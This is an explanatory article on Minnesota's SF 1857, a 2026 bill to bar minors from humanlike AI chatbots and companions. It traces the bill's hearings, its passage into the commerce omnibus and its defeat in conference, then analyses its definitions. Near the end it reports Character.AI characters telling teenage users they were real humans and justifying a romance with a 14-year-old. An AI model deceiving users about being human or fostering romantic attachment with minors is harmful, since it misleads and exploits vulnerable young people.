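# Minnesota's Proposed Ban on AI Chatbots for Minors

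## The bill, its sponsors and the rest of the package

Senate File 1857 (SF 1857) is a Minnesota bill that would have made companies keep people under 18 off certain artificial intelligence chatbots. The latest text, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1857* (2026), would have required anyone operating or distributing such a chatbot to ensure that minors could not use, buy or converse with it. People injured by a violation could have sued, and the state attorney general could have sought a civil penalty of up to $5 million. The ban would have started on January 15, 2027, and companies with underage users would have had to wind down the service before then without harming those users. SF 1857 did not become law in 2026 because House and Senate negotiators dropped it from a larger commerce bill in May.

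The bill was introduced on February 24, 2025, according to the official header of the Minnesota Legislature's *S.F. No. 1857*, though most news coverage of it dates from March 2026. The original text, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1857* (2025), already barred minors from using chatbots "for recreational purposes" and carried the same maximum penalty. A House companion followed on March 6, 2025, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 1991*. MPR News' *Artificial intelligence and legislation* (2025) counted dozens of AI bills that year, none of which passed on its own. A Senate hearing on the bill drew wide notice in March 2026. A committee then recommended an amended version in a report of April 7, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *SF 1857*.

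### Chatbots and AI companions

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. When a user sends a message, the company's software combines its standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message into one text. The model then assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Some newer systems search the web or produce a hidden draft first, but they still generate text one piece at a time.

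The probabilities come from training. A developer first has the model predict the next words across a very large amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the errors. Further training on sample answers and ratings makes the model more likely to produce a useful, polite reply than to simply continue a document. Nobody writes the replies in advance. Developers can make some subjects less likely through training and can add filters that block certain messages, but they have no complete list of possible outputs to check.

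ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that people use for tasks such as homework, emails and computer code. An AI companion is a system that a company designs, markets or optimizes to form a continuing social or emotional bond with its user. A well-known example is Character.AI, where users chat with invented or borrowed characters, each with its own name and manner. Both kinds of product can use the same underlying technology, but they differ in what the company builds around the model. In a companion, standing instructions give the character a personality and a backstory. The software also saves notes from earlier chats and adds them to the model's input before each reply, so the character can bring up an argument from last week. Some services also send messages that prompt the user to come back.

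In practice, the two kinds of product overlap. A teenager can confide in ChatGPT for months, or ask a Character.AI persona for help with algebra. Which products the ban would cover therefore depends on the bill's definitions, which its sponsors rewrote between 2025 and 2026.

### The sponsors

Senator Erin Maye Quade of Apple Valley, the bill's chief author, belongs to the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party (DFL), Minnesota's branch of the Democratic Party. Her co-author, Eric Lucero of St. Michael, is a Republican who works in cybersecurity. Minnesota Reformer's *Minnesota lawmakers seek to regulate artificial intelligence* places them on opposite sides of the political spectrum, but they had already worked together on AI, sponsoring Minnesota's 2023 law on deepfakes (digitally altered images or videos of events that never happened). The law created civil and criminal liability for sexual deepfakes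 made without the subject's consent.

Lucero and Maye Quade support regulation for different reasons. Lucero talks about upholding the Constitution, protecting privacy and giving individuals some power against very large companies, and much of his concern is about what the government can do with the data those companies hold. Maye Quade's argument is closer to product safety. According to the Reformer, she says technology companies have spent decades presenting the damage from unregulated products as an unavoidable consequence of innovation. She dismisses the complaint that firms cannot follow 50 sets of state rules, since the same firms promise to cure cancer. Both senators said they did not oppose AI itself. Maye Quade had been talking to AI companies and thought a compromise was possible, but she was prepared to proceed even if they opposed her.

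In coverage of the March hearing, Maye Quade makes the case for the chatbot ban, while Lucero's quoted remarks deal with privacy and police searches. Lucero's sponsorship still mattered because he was the only Republican among SF 1857's five Senate authors, and a DFL bill needed at least one Republican vote to pass the House. The ACLU of Minnesota's *2026 Legislative Session Report* (2026) describes a House split evenly that year, with 67 seats for each party, and a one-seat DFL majority in the Senate, which was enough to pass a bill there on party votes alone.

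### The hearing of March 9, 2026

Maye Quade took a package of five bills to the Senate Judiciary and Public Safety Committee on Monday, March 9. MPR News' *Minnesota lawmakers debate banning AI chatbot use by kids* lists them: the chatbot ban, a duty to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, bans on AI in health insurance review and in product pricing, and a ban on reverse warrants, a type of police data request. The committee probably did not take testimony on all five, although MPR and the Reformer both describe it as considering them all. FastDemocracy's *SF 1856* marks the insurance bill "Not heard" that day, and FOX 9's *Minnesota AI restrictions* counts only two bills heard. Reporters quoted testimony only on the chatbot ban and reverse warrants, which fits FOX 9's count.

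Arguing for the ban, Maye Quade told the committee that companies know they are enticing children, because they offer chatbot personalities modeled on characters that interest only children. She cited numerous cases in which children attempted suicide after asking chatbots about it, and FOX 9 quotes her on children as young as nine dying by suicide, developing eating disorders or hurting themselves. The news reports do not give details of the individual cases, and a suicide attempt that follows a conversation with a chatbot does not prove that the conversation caused it. She also argued that chatbots are not yet so central to anyone's life that the state cannot regulate them, and that the companies have not earned the trust to regulate themselves.

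The Reformer also reports Maye Quade's argument that a chatbot could bring up virtually any topic with a child, including disturbing ones. Of her arguments, this one bears most directly on the choice of a ban over a milder rule. If nobody writes a chatbot's replies in advance, a law against particular replies depends on training and filters that will sometimes fail. A law against access avoids that weakness but depends on telling children from adults. Maye Quade said it would largely be up to the companies to work out the internal changes.

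Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a trade group for dozens of technology companies, replied that children deserve protection but that SF 1857 would cut them off from useful tools and make Minnesota "an outlier." Catlin said other states had passed rules for companion chatbots that address specific harms, for instance by limiting exposure to harmful content or requiring suicide-prevention protocols. Maye Quade answered that a tougher approach was needed because AI companies had yet to adopt meaningful safety measures for young users.

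Both sides said publicly that children need protection, but they disagreed about whether safeguards inside the product can provide it. Neither fully answered the other's argument. Catlin cited laws that other states had passed, but did not show that children are safer under them. Maye Quade cited what companies had failed to do voluntarily, which leaves open how they would behave under a legal duty backed by penalties. The committee held the bills over for more work.

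### The other bills

Industry representatives also objected generally to the March package, arguing that separate state laws would add up to a patchwork too burdensome for some companies. This is the main objection on record to three of the bills, which cover disclosure, insurance review and pricing.

The disclosure bill is the one most closely related to the chatbot ban. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1886* (2026) would make it an unfair or deceptive trade practice for a business to let someone converse with AI without disclosing it. Even with a notice, a business could be liable if it misled a reasonable person into believing they were talking to a human. Any person using AI "in the course of business" would also have to offer a human alternative. That requirement is broad, but the text counts electronic communication as an alternative, so a staffed email address might be enough. The remedies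 match those in SF 1857, with statutory damages of up to $1,000 for an injured individual and a penalty of up to $5 million in a case brought by the attorney general. BillTrack50's *MN SF1886* lists the bill as in committee from March 18 and dead on May 18. Its language did not become law another way either. The commerce act that passed that month, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 124--H.F.No. 4188*, adds nothing to chapter 325M of the state's statutes, where both SF 1886 and SF 1857 would have gone.

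The insurance bill did better after its backers accepted a weaker limit on AI. SF 1856 covers utilization review, in which a health insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary. The Minnesota Legislature's text of the bill prohibited AI in that process altogether. A physician would have had to attest in writing that nobody had used it, and any denial that broke the rule would have been void. Doctors wanted some kind of limit. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA Priority AI Utilization Review Language Heads to Conference Committee* (2026) cites a national survey in which 74% of physicians reported that denials had risen over five years and 60% worried that AI would push them higher. These figures reflect doctors' impressions, not insurers' denial rates. The version the Senate put into its commerce omnibus (a single bill that combines many proposals) let insurers use AI to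 process claims and approve care, and required human involvement only for denials.

The House version of the omnibus had no such provision, but the conference committee, the panel of House and Senate members that settles differences between the two chambers' texts, kept it. *Key MMA Priorities Signed into Law by Gov. Walz* (2026), from the Minnesota Medical Association, reports that Governor Tim Walz signed the omnibus on May 27. A Minnesota-licensed physician practicing in the same or a closely related specialty as the treating provider must now review and issue every denial. As the association describes it, the law does not obviously stop an insurer from using AI to flag claims that a physician then denies.

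The bill on reverse warrants, SF 1120, restricts the government rather than AI companies. An ordinary warrant names a suspect or a place. *Bill Summary H.F. 103* (Hopkins, 2026), a House staff analysis of the companion bill, describes two kinds of search that work in reverse. In a reverse-location search, police ask a technology company for every device that was in an area at a given time. In a reverse-keyword search, they ask for everyone who searched for a certain phrase. The Reformer notes that the phrase may be one people typed into an AI chatbot, which links the bill to the rest of the package.

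Lucero argued that such requests are too vague about the person, the place and the things sought to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. Drew Evans, head of the state Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, called them a "critical investigative tool" in written testimony. Jay Henthorne, the police chief of Richfield, pointed out that a judge must approve each one and said a ban would make suspects in serious crimes much harder to identify. A judge's approval does not fully answer Lucero's complaint that a request covering everyone nearby gives the judge no particular person to assess.

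The committee set SF 1120 aside on March 9, according to FastDemocracy's *SF 1120*, but the Senate later included the proposal in its public safety legislation. The conference committee left it out on May 8, the Minnesota House's *‘One and done’* reports, and both chambers then passed the package without it, according to the Minnesota House's *Public safety policy package heads for governor's desk*. The separate House bill never reached a floor vote. Apart from added authors, the last step recorded in the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 103* is a March 2 referral to the public safety committee. The ACLU of Minnesota, which campaigned for the ban, writes that Minnesota became the first legislative body to pass one, a claim that can be true only of the Senate.

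The pricing bill would have banned the use of AI for dynamic pricing, in which software keeps changing a product's price. A proposal on the same subject came up in 2025. The 2026 bill's path is the least clear of the group, but the title of the May commerce act lists no such ban.

Two more proposals belong to the wider effort, though neither was among the five on the March 9 list. One, HF 1606, bans nudification technology, software that turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a pornographic image. Its Senate companion, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1119*, dates from February 6, 2025. MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban* describes the case of Molly Kelley, one of 80 Minnesota women whose pictures one man altered in this way. Kelley complained that existing remedies require victims to show that someone spread the images, which they often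 cannot do. HF 1606 avoids this problem by restricting access to the software. It passed the Senate 65–0 and the House 132–1 and went to Walz for signature. The one opponent, Republican Representative Drew Roach, argued that it did not address the root cause. The votes suggest that TechNet's warning about outliers may carry little weight with legislators, since nearly all of them were willing to make Minnesota the first state with such a ban.

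The other is SF 4114, introduced on March 4, 2026, which would ask voters to amend the state constitution to say that AI has no right to free speech. Maye Quade defended it by citing a lawsuit over a Florida teenager's suicide, in which Character.AI had claimed First Amendment protection for its chatbot's output. Bomboy (2026), in *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*, reports the main objection, made by John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, that AI is a tool people use to write and research, and that those people keep their own right to speak. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that state constitutions have traditionally been used to extend liberties. Bomboy reported in mid-April that the proposal had been referred to the Judiciary and Public Safety Committee. Both chambers had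 to approve it before it could go to voters in November.

| Bill | What it would do | Main objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SF 1886, disclosure | Make businesses reveal that a customer is talking to AI and offer a human | Patchwork of state rules | Died in committee, May 2026 |
| SF 1856, health insurance | Ban AI from utilization review | Patchwork of state rules | Narrower version signed May 27, 2026: a physician must issue every denial |
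| SF 1120, reverse warrants | Stop government from seeking data on everyone in an area or everyone who searched a phrase | Police lose a way to find unknown suspects | Conference committee left it out, May 2026 |
| AI-driven pricing | Ban dynamic pricing by AI | Patchwork of state rules | Not in the 2026 commerce act |
| HF 1606, nudification | Prohibit access to software that makes pornographic images from ordinary photos | Does not reach the root cause | Passed both chambers; sent to the governor |
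| SF 4114, free speech | Ask voters to declare that AI has no right to free speech | Would burden people who speak by means of AI | In a Senate committee in mid-April 2026 |

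## How the ban advanced and was dropped in May 2026

SF 1857 went a full year without a hearing. The Senate sent it to the Commerce and Consumer Protection Committee in February 2025. For the next twelve months, the action list that FastDemocracy copies from the Minnesota Legislature shows only senators adding their names as authors. Minnesota's legislative terms last two years, so a bill left over from the first year can still be taken up in the second, but it lapses when the term ends.

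On February 26, 2026, the Senate moved the bill to the Judiciary and Public Safety Committee, which held it over after the March 9 hearing. On March 16, the committee amended it and sent it back to Commerce. It is unclear how firmly the members backed it. According to the entry for that meeting, they passed it on "without recommendation," which a committee does when it wants colleagues to consider a bill that it does not want to endorse. But the entry for the formal report two days later has the ordinary wording, "To pass as amended."

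The Commerce committee took up the bill on March 27. MCC, probably the Minnesota Catholic Conference, argued in its *Written Testimony in Support of Protecting Minors* (2026) that children gain little from unlimited access to chatbots designed to affirm whatever they type, and that those who talk to chatbots instead of family and friends may become more isolated. Suicide-prevention advocates also testified, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to bar minors from recreational AI chatbots* (2026), an AI-written summary that garbles some names and may be unreliable. It describes a speaker from Suicide Awareness Voices of Education arguing that AI companions cannot give children responsible, caring support. That argument applies less clearly to a student who asks ChatGPT about algebra.

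The committee amended the bill again and recommended that the Senate pass it. On April 8, the Minnesota Legislature posted the second engrossment of SF 1857, which is the bill's text with all amendments so far included. Most of the changes since 2025 were to the definitions, and the title now referred to chatbots used "for conversational purposes" rather than recreational ones.

The Senate gave SF 1857 its second reading on April 7. Minnesota requires three readings in each chamber, on separate days. The first introduces a bill, the second places it among the bills ready for floor debate, and the third comes just before the final vote. SF 1857 never reached a third reading under its own number. Also on April 7, Matt Klein, the DFL senator who chaired the Commerce committee, joined Maye Quade, Lucero, Zaynab Mohamed and Clare Oumou Verbeten as an author of the bill. Klein later led the Senate's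 side of the negotiations on the commerce bill.

### Into the commerce omnibus

A separate Senate vote would have done little for the ban, because its House companion, HF 1991, had stalled. That bill, whose chief author was DFL Representative Kristi Pursell, had been in the House Commerce Finance and Policy Committee since March 2025, and the Minnesota Legislature's official page for it lists no hearing or committee report. An omnibus bill offered a way around that committee, because the ban could reach the House as part of a Senate package.

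The Senate's package began as a separate bill. According to the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4365* (2026), senators introduced the commerce and consumer protection omnibus on March 11, and committees reported amended versions on April 20 and 27. The House passed its own commerce bill on April 23 by 122 votes to 12, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4188* (2026). The House bill did not include the ban.

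Both chambers must pass the same bill, under the same number, before it can go to the governor. On April 28 the Senate therefore shelved SF 4365, took up HF 4188 and replaced the House's text with its own. HF 4188 now contained the chatbot ban, which the 122 representatives who had voted for the bill had never considered as part of it.

The Minnesota House Research Department's *Bill Comparison Summary of House File H4188/S4365* (2026), which House and Senate staff wrote jointly, places the ban in sections 13 and 14 of the Senate's consumer protection article. Its short description of the ban matches the main parts of SF 1857.

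The Senate debated the package on April 29 and adopted changes to pages 17, 25, 46, 64 and 67 of the text, according to its journal (Minnesota Senate, 2026). None of those pages contained the ban, which came between the nudification section on pages 31 to 33 and the securities rules on page 46. The change on page 25, for example, was to a section on "trusted contacts," people a bank may call when it suspects that someone is defrauding a customer (Minnesota Legislature, *Commerce Policy*, 2026). Republicans lost votes on six other amendments, on subjects including reinsurance, hospital charges and criminal penalties for nudification. Nobody moved to delete or narrow the ban, so it left the floor unchanged.

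Maye Quade did propose a different amendment, which would have barred competitors from setting prices through a shared pricing algorithm. It was narrower than the ban on AI pricing in her March package. The Senate's president ruled that the amendment was not germane, meaning it was too far from the bill's subject.

The package then passed 41–23. All 34 DFL senators voted for it, along with seven Republicans: Jim Abeler, Julia Coleman, Karin Housley, Mark Johnson, Warren Limmer, Carla Nelson and Paul Utke. All the votes against it came from Republicans, including Lucero, the ban's co-author. His vote and the seven Republican votes in favor are weak evidence of how those senators viewed the ban, because they had to accept or reject nine articles together, on matters from reinsurance to telecommunications. Earlier that day, the Senate had also defeated Lucero's amendment to make nudification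 a crime, 31–33.

The DFL did not need any of those seven. It had just used its one-seat Senate majority to pass another bill, SF 4612, by 34 votes to 32 with no Republican support. In the House, it could not pass bills without Republican votes.

HF 4188 returned to the House on May 6. If the House had accepted the Senate's changes, the ban would have gone to Governor Walz as part of the bill. Instead, the House refused and asked for a conference committee. It had passed a bill with four articles and received one with nine, including articles on health insurance and a prescription drug council that its own version lacked, so the refusal was not a judgment on chatbots.

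### The conference vote of May 13

Each chamber votes on a conference committee's text as a whole and cannot amend it. The House sent two DFL members (Erin Koegel and Steve Elkins) and two Republicans (Tim O'Driscoll and Bernie Perryman) to this committee. The Senate sent three DFL members (Klein, Judy Seeberger and Nick Frentz) and one Republican, Zach Duckworth, who had voted against the package in April.

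The panel met on May 12. The agenda, the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Conference Committee on HF 4188* (2026), scheduled a side-by-side staff explanation of the two texts, public testimony and discussion. The panel voted the next day, and the Minnesota Legislature's *Conference committee nixes meat raffle prize increase, insurance loophole fix* reports that the ban failed because it received no House Republican support. The rules required a vote from each party, and neither of the two House Republicans on the panel, O'Driscoll and Perryman, voted for the ban. The published account does not list the other conferees' votes, but it attributes the defeat to the House Republicans alone.

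O'Driscoll said the provision would probably be "somewhat problematic" to enforce. The account doesn't explain what problem he had in mind, but the objection has some basis in the text, since SF 1857 required companies to keep minors out without specifying how. An amendment could have named acceptable methods of checking age or set a later starting date. O'Driscoll instead suggested that legislators set up a committee in the next session to consider technology bills, and possibly work with the state Department of Commerce on a new technology statute.

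The same requirement defeated other proposals that day, so the chatbot ban could have failed without being unusually unpopular. Both parties used the requirement. House Republicans also withheld their votes from a ban on selling dogs and cats in pet stores. House DFL members blocked a proposal to raise the value of prizes at meat raffles, a charity game popular in Minnesota bars, to $200. When the raffle proposal came back with a ban on online sweepstakes games attached, House Republicans blocked it.

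House Republicans supported some other AI regulation. The conferees adopted the rule that an insurer may not deny coverage on the basis of AI alone, and under the two-party requirement at least one Republican must have agreed to it. They also amended the new law on nudification technology so that penalties would go to a fund for crime victims. Walz had signed that law a week earlier, on May 6, after nearly every House Republican voted for it. Both measures address a specific use of AI, while the chatbot ban would have gone further by barring minors from a whole class of products. However, O'Driscoll's recorded objection was about enforcement, not scope.

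The nudification ban also had the advantage of not depending on the conference. The Senate had included it in the omnibus, but both chambers had also passed it as a separate bill. The staff comparison shows that separate laws already covered several other Senate provisions by the time the conferees met, including a ban on virtual-currency kiosks, which sell cryptocurrency for cash, and a rule on insurance for homes that police damage during a search. The chatbot ban could pass only as part of the omnibus, because HF 1991 had never left committee.

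The tied House affected the ban twice. Neither party could push a bill through committee over the other's objection. The omnibus got the ban past that obstacle, then took it to a conference where O'Driscoll and Koegel, their parties' leaders on the House Commerce committee, each had a seat. Supporters of a DFL bill needed one of 67 Republicans on the House floor, but one of only two in the conference.

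The ban had conservative support outside the Legislature. The Minnesota Family Council, a conservative Christian organization that usually opposes the DFL on social questions, endorsed both SF 1857 and HF 1991 in *Outlawing Chatbot Companies from having Minor Users* (2026). Neither its support nor Lucero's won a Republican vote where the ban needed one. HF 1991 had no Republican author to argue for it in the party's House caucus.

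The decision could still be reversed, because the chairs left the conference report open for several days while they sought an agreement on insurance coverage of home nursing for children with complex medical needs. Duckworth hoped to use the delay to restore the raffle language. The final act went to the governor without the chatbot ban.

Representative Smith joined Pursell and Mary Frances Clardy as an author of HF 1991 on May 14, the day after the conference vote. This was the bill's last entry of the session in the Minnesota Legislature's action list. The bill had not had a hearing and only four days remained, so another author could do little to help it.

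### The social media law that passed

Within days of rejecting the chatbot ban, the Legislature did restrict what minors can do online by passing HF 4138, which regulates social media accounts for children under 16. The House introduced the bill on March 9, the day of the first hearing on SF 1857. According to the LegiPlex (2026) tracker, the House passed an amended version on May 12, one day before the conference vote on chatbots. The Senate took up the bill in place of its own version, SF 4696, and passed it with changes on May 15. The House accepted those changes the next day, which avoided a conference committee. Walz signed the bill on May 26, and it became Chapter 111 of the year's laws.

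The law grew out of a proposal by Republican Representative Peggy Scott. *Rep. Scott Legislative Update* (Scott, 2026) describes an early version that would have made platforms use age-estimation technology and close the accounts of children aged 15 and under. That version also dealt with parental consent and would have banned addictive features and targeted advertising for minors. By the end of the session, *Evenly-split House compromises to pass major legislation, finish session on time* (Minnesota Legislature, 2026) summarized the measure's provisions as age monitoring and verification, parental approval and special treatment for accounts of children under 16.

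| | Chatbot ban | Social media law |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | SF 1857 and HF 1991; later part of HF 4188 | HF 4138 and SF 4696 |
| Who it covers | Under 18 | Under 16 |
| Main approach | Companies must keep minors out | Age checks, parental approval and limits on accounts |
| Chief House author | Kristi Pursell, DFL | Peggy Scott, Republican |
| House committee reports | None | Three, between March 23 and April 27 |
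| Final step | Conference committee rejected it May 13, 2026 | Governor signed it May 26, 2026 |

If O'Driscoll meant that the state cannot expect companies to tell children from adults, this comparison weakens his objection, because the social media bill has a similar difficulty and the House Commerce committee sent it forward on April 7. He may instead have meant that it is hard to decide which products count as chatbots. A rule about "conversing" with software can also reach services that people use without signing in, whereas a social media platform has an account to restrict.

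Two other differences probably mattered more. The social media law lets parents approve an account, but SF 1857 had no exception for parents who wanted their child to use a chatbot. That made Scott's bill easier to support for legislators who want families to decide. Scott's bill also had a Republican in charge and spent seven weeks in House committees, where members of both parties could change it before the floor vote. Legislators from both parties signed on as authors as it advanced. The chatbot ban reached House negotiators as finished Senate language, with less than a week left in the session.

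It is unclear whether the ban was dropped because of its content or because of how it moved through the legislature. A version of SF 1857 with parental consent might also have failed in the conference, and the existing version might have won over some Republicans if the House had held hearings on it. The tied House did agree on a child-safety law for technology companies when one of its own Republican members carried it.

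### What would have to happen in 2027

SF 1857 and HF 1991 both expired when the Legislature ended its session on May 18. A Minnesota Family Council page updated on June 21 still labeled the bills "Active," but neither could advance. To pass the ban in the session that opens on January 12, 2027, supporters would have to introduce it again under a new number and restart the committee process.

Any legislator can introduce the same text again, whether or not its 2026 sponsors still hold their seats. The dates would have to change, since the old starting date is only three days after the new session begins.

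A ban's chances of passing depend more on the membership of both chambers than on the bill's wording. All 201 legislative seats were on the ballot in November 2026, and 26 House members had announced their retirement before the session ended. If the DFL had majorities in both chambers and its members stayed united, it could pass a ban without Republican votes. Another tie in the House would leave the same problem as in 2026, and a Republican majority in either chamber would let that party decide whether the bill got a hearing there.

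O'Driscoll's suggested technology committee is the most specific plan for 2027 to come out of the conference. It could help a future ban by giving House members of both parties a place to work out enforcement before the last week of a session, as they did with social media. It could also delay a ban, since a new committee asked to write a general technology statute would have many other subjects to cover. O'Driscoll did not commit to supporting any particular limit on minors' access.

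## Which chatbots the ban would cover

Supporters who bring the ban back in 2027 could work from three versions of SF 1857, each covering different products. The 2025 version applied to almost any program that can hold a conversation, but only when a minor used it for recreation. The first engrossment, which contains the Judiciary committee's amendments of March 2026, dropped that condition and applied only to AI that behaves as though it were human or had feelings. The second engrossment, which includes the Commerce committee's later changes, added an exemption for assistants in consumer devices such as phones and smart speakers.

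### From any program to humanlike AI

The bill introduced in the Minnesota Legislature defined a chatbot as any computer program "designed to simulate conversation with human users, especially over the internet." This definition did not require AI, so it would cover a help window on a store's website that matches keywords to prewritten answers, or a video game character that picks its lines from a script.

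The phrase "recreational purposes" limited the reach of this definition. The text made it unlawful to let a minor access a chatbot for recreation, but did not define recreation or make clear whose purpose counted. In the ban itself, the purpose seems to be the minor's. A separate rule on proof of age applied to anyone who "offers chatbot services for recreational purposes," which points to the company's purpose instead. The two can differ. For example, OpenAI could offer ChatGPT for work and study while a 15-year-old uses it to write jokes. A company also can't know what a user wants before the conversation starts, and a single conversation can move from algebra to gossip. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1742*, which has much the same wording, avoids part of this problem by covering only companion chatbots.

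The Minnesota Legislature's first engrossment changed the definition of a chatbot to cover only generative AI (software that produces new text, sound or images) that people could interact with in something like a conversation. The chatbot also had to behave in a way that would make a reasonable person believe it was conveying that it had "humanity, sentience, emotions, or desires." The definition therefore no longer covered scripted programs or generative chatbots with a plain, impersonal manner.

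The new title referred to "conversational purposes," but the ban no longer depended on purpose. If a chatbot met the definition, minors could not use it at all, whether for flirting or for chemistry homework. The amendment covered fewer products than the 2025 text but more uses of each one.

A chatbot can meet the reasonable-person test even if nobody mistakes it for a human. A teenager who knows that a character is software can still read "I was so lonely without you" as an expression of emotion. A notice that the user is talking to AI would not necessarily take a product outside the definition, because the notice contradicts a claim to be human but not a display of emotions or desires. The South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 168* (2026) has a similar test that is harder to meet, because a reasonable person must believe that the AI actually is human or has feelings.

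Minnesota's test doesn't specify whether a single remark is enough or a pattern is required. The "reasonable person" is presumably an adult, although a six-year-old will believe things about a talking bear that an adult won't. The bill also gives no examples. A federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026), gives some for its own test of whether users would think they were talking to a human, including explicit claims to be sentient or human, simulated emotional dependence and simulated romance. A similar list in SF 1857 would give companies a clearer idea of what to remove, and it might help against the constitutional objection that the bill is too vague.

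The second engrossment differs from the first by a single sentence, which appears in the definitions of both a chatbot and an AI companion. The sentence exempts a consumer electronic device that has a speaker and a voice or text interface and "acts as a voice- or text-activated virtual assistant."

Under the 2025 definition in SF 1857, minors could not have used any chatbot for fun, although schoolwork was probably still allowed. The definition in the second engrossment, the last version of the bill, excludes impersonal chatbots, so minors could use those for anything. People often describe SF 1857 as a bill that bans minors from chatbots, which fits the 2025 text better than the second engrossment.

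Bomboy was still using the broader description in mid-April, though it no longer matched the bill and the Legislature had already posted the second engrossment. Some opponents may also have argued against wording that was already gone. An undated notice on the events site Meetup asked technology workers to testify before the Senate Commerce committee against a ban on "recreational" chatbots and a proof-of-age requirement. The Judiciary committee had removed both phrases before the Commerce committee took up the bill on March 27. However, the Legislature's copy of the first engrossment has a posting date of April 6, so the organizers may have had only the old text.

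### The AI companion definition

The 2026 versions define AI companions as systems "specifically designed, marketed, or optimized to form ongoing social or emotional bonds" with people. Any one of the three is enough, so a company that advertises an ordinary chatbot as a friend would be selling a companion. "Optimized" could cover more products, because a developer may adjust a model to keep people talking without intending to build a friend. "Specifically" probably limits this, since it suggests that the developer must be aiming for the bond. A system remains a companion even if it also provides information or completes tasks, so adding a homework helper would not exempt a product.

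The bill then lists five ways in which companions try to build an emotional relationship. The examples here are illustrations, not part of the text:

1. Expressing or inviting emotional attachment, as when a character writes "I missed you."
2. Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship. A notification that a character feels lonely would count, but a reminder to finish a Spanish lesson would not.
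3. Depicting nonverbal emotional support, such as an animated figure that opens its arms or a line of text that describes a hug.
4. Giving praise that a reasonable user would consider excessive and designed to foster attachment. "Good answer" is neither.
5. Offering more intimacy in return for engagement or payment, for instance a character that turns romantic after a week of daily chats or on a paid plan.

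The list ends in "or," so one of these behaviors is probably enough. A product may not have to show any of them, because the sentence about design and marketing could be the whole definition, with the list only describing how companions usually work. This may not matter much in practice, since a product that forms emotional bonds would probably do at least one of the five.

*The Chatbot Moment* (2026), a Future of Privacy Forum survey of 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, distinguishes three ways of defining a companion: by what the system can do, how it behaves, or what its maker designed or marketed it to do. Minnesota's definition combines behavior with the maker's intent. A definition based on capability would cover many more systems, since most language models can play a friend if a user asks. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that such definitions may include general-purpose assistants,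 tutoring tools and wellness apps. Minnesota's companion definition mostly avoids this, but its chatbot definition does not depend on intent and could cover the same products.

### What the two prohibitions forbid

SF 1857 has two prohibitions, and both have drafting problems. Under clause (a), a person must ensure that any chatbot they operate or distribute "does not make chatbots available to minors." Read literally, this restricts only a chatbot that gives minors access to other chatbots. A court would almost certainly read it as a ban on offering chatbots to minors, because the literal reading would give the bill hardly any effect.

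The odd wording may come from a template. *Model State Law*, which the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen wrote for state legislators, has nearly the same sentence, but with "restricted human-like AI features" where Minnesota has "chatbots." Both texts also contain the phrase "humanity, sentience, emotions, or desires" and a nearly identical line about nudging users to return. SF 1857 lets companies wind down service gradually for children who have become attached to a chatbot, which Public Citizen also recommends. The template is undated, so it is unclear who borrowed from whom.

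Public Citizen's version keeps minors away from certain features and lets a company give them a chatbot without those features. The South Dakota Legislature's bill also allows this explicitly. Minnesota's clause (a) restricts the whole product, but a company could probably still offer minors a version without humanlike behavior, because that version would no longer meet the definition of a chatbot. The company would have to infer this from the definition, though, and would be liable if a court decided it had not removed enough of the humanlike behavior.

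Clause (b) is harder to make sense of. It applies to anyone operating AI systems that "primarily function as AI companions," but it requires them to keep minors away from any "chatbots" they operate or distribute, and the bill defines that word separately.

Most companions meet both definitions, but some may not. A virtual pet that uses machine learning to choose among prewritten messages of affection is arguably an AI companion, but it isn't generative. A companion designed to form a bond might offer emotional support every evening while repeating that it is a program without feelings, and its maker could argue that it never conveys humanity or emotion.

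Read literally, clause (b) would leave both products available to minors. It would also add nothing to the bill, since clause (a) already bars every product that counts as a chatbot. Courts usually try to avoid readings that leave a provision with no effect, so a judge might decide that "chatbots" in clause (b) includes companions. The joint staff summary from the Minnesota House Research Department supports this reading, because it describes the section as keeping minors from "chatbots and AI companions." But a staff summary is not law, and a judge could instead apply the bill's definition as written. Replacing "any chatbots" in clause (b) with "those systems" would remove the doubt.

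### Seven products under the bill

No court has interpreted SF 1857, so any account of how it would apply to particular products is analysis. The table compares the 2025 text with the second engrossment.

| Product | Would the 2025 text cover it? | Would the second engrossment cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT | Yes, for recreational use | Depends on whether its friendly phrases convey emotions or desires |
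| School tutor | Probably not | Depends on its manner; the educational purpose is irrelevant |
| Shop's service bot | Probably not | Not if scripted; otherwise depends on its manner |
| Game character | Yes, even if scripted | Not if scripted; otherwise depends on how a court treats fiction |
| Talking toy | Yes | Yes, if it uses generative AI, unless it counts as a virtual assistant |
| Phone's built-in assistant | Yes, for recreational use | No |

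**Character.AI** is the clearest case. ParentsTogether Action (2025), a family advocacy group, reports that a dermatologist character on the service told a user identified as 13 that it was a real human, and that a character modeled on the singer Chappell Roan explained to a user identified as 14 why a romantic relationship between them was fine. Claiming to be human directly meets the chatbot definition, and the romance invites emotional attachment, one of the listed companion behaviors. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Companions Are Not Kids' Friends* reports that assessments of several companion platforms also found false claims of "realness" and sentience.

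Character.AI could argue that its characters are fiction and that users know it. This defense is weak for characters that claim to be real, but better for a character that only explains algebra in a flat tone. The outcome would then depend on whether the "system" is each character or the whole service, which the bill does not specify. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* (2025) reports that the company had already announced in October 2025, before the Senate hearings, that it would end unrestricted conversations for users under 18. The ban would have legally required a stricter version of that policy.

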